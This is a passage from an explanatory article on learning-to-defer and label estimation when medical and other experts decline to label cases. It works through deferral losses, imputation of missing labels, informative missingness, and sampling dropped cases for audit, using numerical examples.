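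Asking more doctors would only add votes for "healthy", and an automatic system might stop asking after two. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that consults experts in turn until it is confident enough in their combined label. On a set of tweets about the weather, it needed about six answers per tweet to reach 88% accuracy, while a version that always asked the same number of people needed 12.

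The calculation assumes that experts make independent errors. If two experts are each right 80% of the time and agree on a yes-or-no question, the system's confidence is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%. If experts guess "healthy" whenever a photograph is blurred, their errors are not independent, but a system with a 90% threshold would still accept the answer after two guesses. Follow-up examinations would reveal mistakes that more opinions of the same kind would miss.

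### Learning to defer from incomplete records

A system that can pass cases to an expert does not strictly need to predict refusals. It needs to know whether the model or the expert is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier to predict the label and a rejector to choose who decides. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, give a general form of the loss that includes a fee for consulting each expert. With one model and one expert, the loss on a case is

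- 1 if the model decides and is wrong, and 0 if it is right
- the fee, plus 1 if the expert decides and is wrong.

The system should therefore defer when the expert's chance of error plus the fee is below the model's chance of error. If the model is wrong 30% of the time on a given type of case, the expert is wrong 10% of the time, and the fee is 0.05, deferring has an expected loss of 0.15, compared with 0.30 for using the model. The loss jumps between fixed values, so gradient training cannot minimise it directly. Both papers use a smooth replacement that leads to the same decisions, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

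The loss is undefined when an expert declines to label a case, because a blank is neither right nor wrong. Standard methods avoid the problem by requiring every expert to label every training case, which is expensive. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) allows for missing labels with the following procedure.

1. A gating network gives each expert, and the classifier, a probability of being chosen for the case. A separate network for each expert predicts what label that expert would give.
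2. The method fills in each missing expert label with probabilities. These depend on the network for that expert and on the correct label, which the method needs for every training case. It also estimates who should have handled the case.
3. If the designer has set workload limits, the method adjusts those estimates to respect them.
4. It retrains all the networks on the completed data, then returns to step 2.

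Nguyen and colleagues compared this with a simple method that chooses only among decision-makers who have labelled the case, and with two methods that fill in all missing labels before learning to defer. They scored each method by plotting the system's accuracy against the share of cases the classifier decides, then multiplying the area under the curve by 100.

| Dataset | Expert labels removed | Simple method | Better of the two fill-in methods | Nguyen and colleagues |
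|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two simulated experts | 30% | 72.8 | 67.4 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-100, two simulated experts | 70% | 67.7 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| Chaoyang, two human experts | 30% | 87.5 | 86.9 | 90.5 |
| Chaoyang, two human experts | 70% | 87.1 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| MiceBone, eight human experts | 30% | 79.7 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| MiceBone, eight human experts | 70% | 81.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |

The new method did best throughout. On MiceBone, it did better with labels missing than the standard method did with all the labels (79.6). The researchers attribute this to experts whose accuracy differed between the training and test images, so small differences on that dataset mean little.

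#### If experts skipped the hard cases

Nguyen and colleagues removed labels at random, so the unlabeled cases were about as hard as the rest. Experts who choose which cases to skip will leave a different set of cases unlabeled.

Suppose a model can't distinguish between 100 scans. Sixty are clear to the expert, who labels 57 of them correctly. The other 40 are hard, and the expert would get half of them right if forced to answer. Instead, the expert skips 30 and gets 5 of the remaining 10 right. The expert is therefore right on 62 of the 70 labeled scans, or 89%. A method that treats the skipped scans as missing at random assumes the same accuracy on all 100.

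If the classifier is right 82% of the time and there is no penalty for consulting the expert, the system will defer all 100 scans to the expert. It will get back 62 correct labels, eight wrong ones and 30 refusals, whereas the classifier would have labelled 82 scans correctly. Forcing the expert to answer would raise the correct labels only to 77.

Filling in the expert's missing labels may worsen the overestimate of the expert's accuracy. In Nguyen and colleagues' method, the correct label influences the filled-in label, which makes the expert look more likely to have been right on a scan that they declined to read.

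Reweighting the recorded cases would not reliably help either, because the weights depend on the chance that each outcome gets recorded. In the setting that Montreuil and colleagues study, the designer knows that chance because the designer decides which extra information to obtain for each training case, but nobody knows the chance that a radiologist would skip a particular scan.

If refusals were recorded, the designer could add a penalty for them to the loss. If a refusal is half as bad as an error, the loss from deferring in this example is 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.23 per scan. The loss from letting the classifier decide is 0.18, so the system should not defer.

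The opposite mistake is to treat every blank as a refusal. Bary and colleagues report "abstentions" of 83% for the weather tweets and 90% for a set of music clips, but these figures count missing labels. Each worker had labelled only part of the collection, and the researchers treated a blank as meaning the expert was unavailable. A developer who read the blanks as refusals would wrongly conclude that nearly every item was too hard to judge.

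*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when to defer, so it does not have to train a deferral system or learn from each expert's past labels. But if the held-out set excludes everything experts refused, conformal prediction's guarantee does not cover those cases.

### Correcting for the blanks

If the file keeps the inputs of unlabelled cases, a developer can try to correct the learned probabilities. The method in *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?* (Sportisse, Schmutz and colleagues, 2023) gives more weight to classes that are less likely to get a label. Suppose a file contains 1,000 scans, and other records show that a tenth of the patients have cancer. If doctors labelled 50 scans "cancer" and 300 "benign", they labelled half of the 100 cancers and a third of the 900 benign cases. Counting each cancer label twice and each benign label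 three times restores the true proportions.

The correction assumes that, within each class, labelled and unlabelled cases look alike. That may be true if doctors label sick patients first. If they label the obvious cancers and leave the faint ones blank, the method counts each obvious cancer twice and still has no faint ones. Sportisse and colleagues give both habits as examples of how labels go missing, and note that it is difficult to test whether missing labels depend on the true class.

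Common ways of learning from unlabelled cases can also make the model more certain where it should be more hesitant. Some fill in the model's own most likely label when it is confident, and others reward the model for low-entropy predictions. Sportisse and colleagues point out that both encourage confidence on unlabelled cases, including any that are unlabelled because experts refused them.

*Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning* recommends modelling the classes together with the chance that a label is missing. Ahfock and McLachlan used this approach to learn from refusals near the class boundary. It works if the assumed pattern of refusals is right, and the paper leaves the effect of a wrong assumption to future research.

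### Showing dropped cases to experts again

A developer who still has the dropped cases can draw a random sample of 300 and present them on a form where experts can decline and give a reason. Choosing the cases that look hardest would exaggerate the refusal rate. The developer should also mix in cases that stayed in the data so that the experts don't know which ones the pipeline dropped, since knowing could prompt them to decline.

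Suppose one expert judges each case, and the experts decline 60 of the 300 dropped cases, or 20%. The standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 300) = 0.023.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.5 percentage points, either way, so the refusal rate among all dropped cases is probably between 15.5% and 24.5%. Halving that margin would take four times as many cases. Having three experts judge each case would reduce it less than tripling the number of cases would, because the experts will often refuse the same ones.

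Having experts review cases that stayed in the data, with the option to decline, can reveal refusals hidden by forced choices. Suppose the pipeline dropped 2,000 of 10,000 cases, and experts decline 12 of a sample of 300 that it kept, or 4%. That implies about 320 refusals among the 8,000 kept cases. If the dropped cases contain about 400 more, an audit of the dropped cases alone would miss nearly half of all refusals.

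The developer can use the same sample to test an abstention rule if they fix the rule beforehand. Suppose the model gives these results on the 300 dropped cases.

| | Expert declines | Expert gives a label |
|---|---|---|
| Model abstains | 36 | 48 |
| Model answers | 24 | 192 |

The rule catches 60% of the refusals and also abstains on 20% of the cases that experts could label. The first figure comes from only 60 refusals, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Reducing that to five points would take about 370 refusals, which would mean sampling more than 1,800 dropped cases. A sample of 300 gives a useful estimate of how often experts refuse, but only a rough test of whether the model abstains on the right cases.

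The model may have been overconfident in answering 24 of the 60 cases that the experts refused, or it may have used evidence that the experts could not see. For a scan, biopsies or follow-up could show which explanation is right. The experts' reasons for refusing also help, because a model need not copy a refusal that came from a lack of expertise. A developer can also use the sample to test whether either of the easier substitutes, the model's entropy or the experts' past disagreement, separates the refused cases from the other 240.

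Rereading can also show that a recorded "uncertain" was never a refusal, as it did for some of the CT findings that Li and colleagues checked.

If no experts are available, a developer can at least estimate how much the missing labels might change a test result. Dervovic and Cashmore, in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, repeatedly fill in the missing labels with plausible values and recalculate the scores, which gives a range instead of a single figure that ignores the missing cases. The method assumes that each case has a definite label, which may not be true of a post the moderation policy does not cover.

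A new sample cannot restore the original refusals. The first radiologist may have seen an old scan that the new radiologist lacks, and standards change, as they did among the GPs in Navarre. If the pipeline deleted the images along with the labels, no one can review those cases again.
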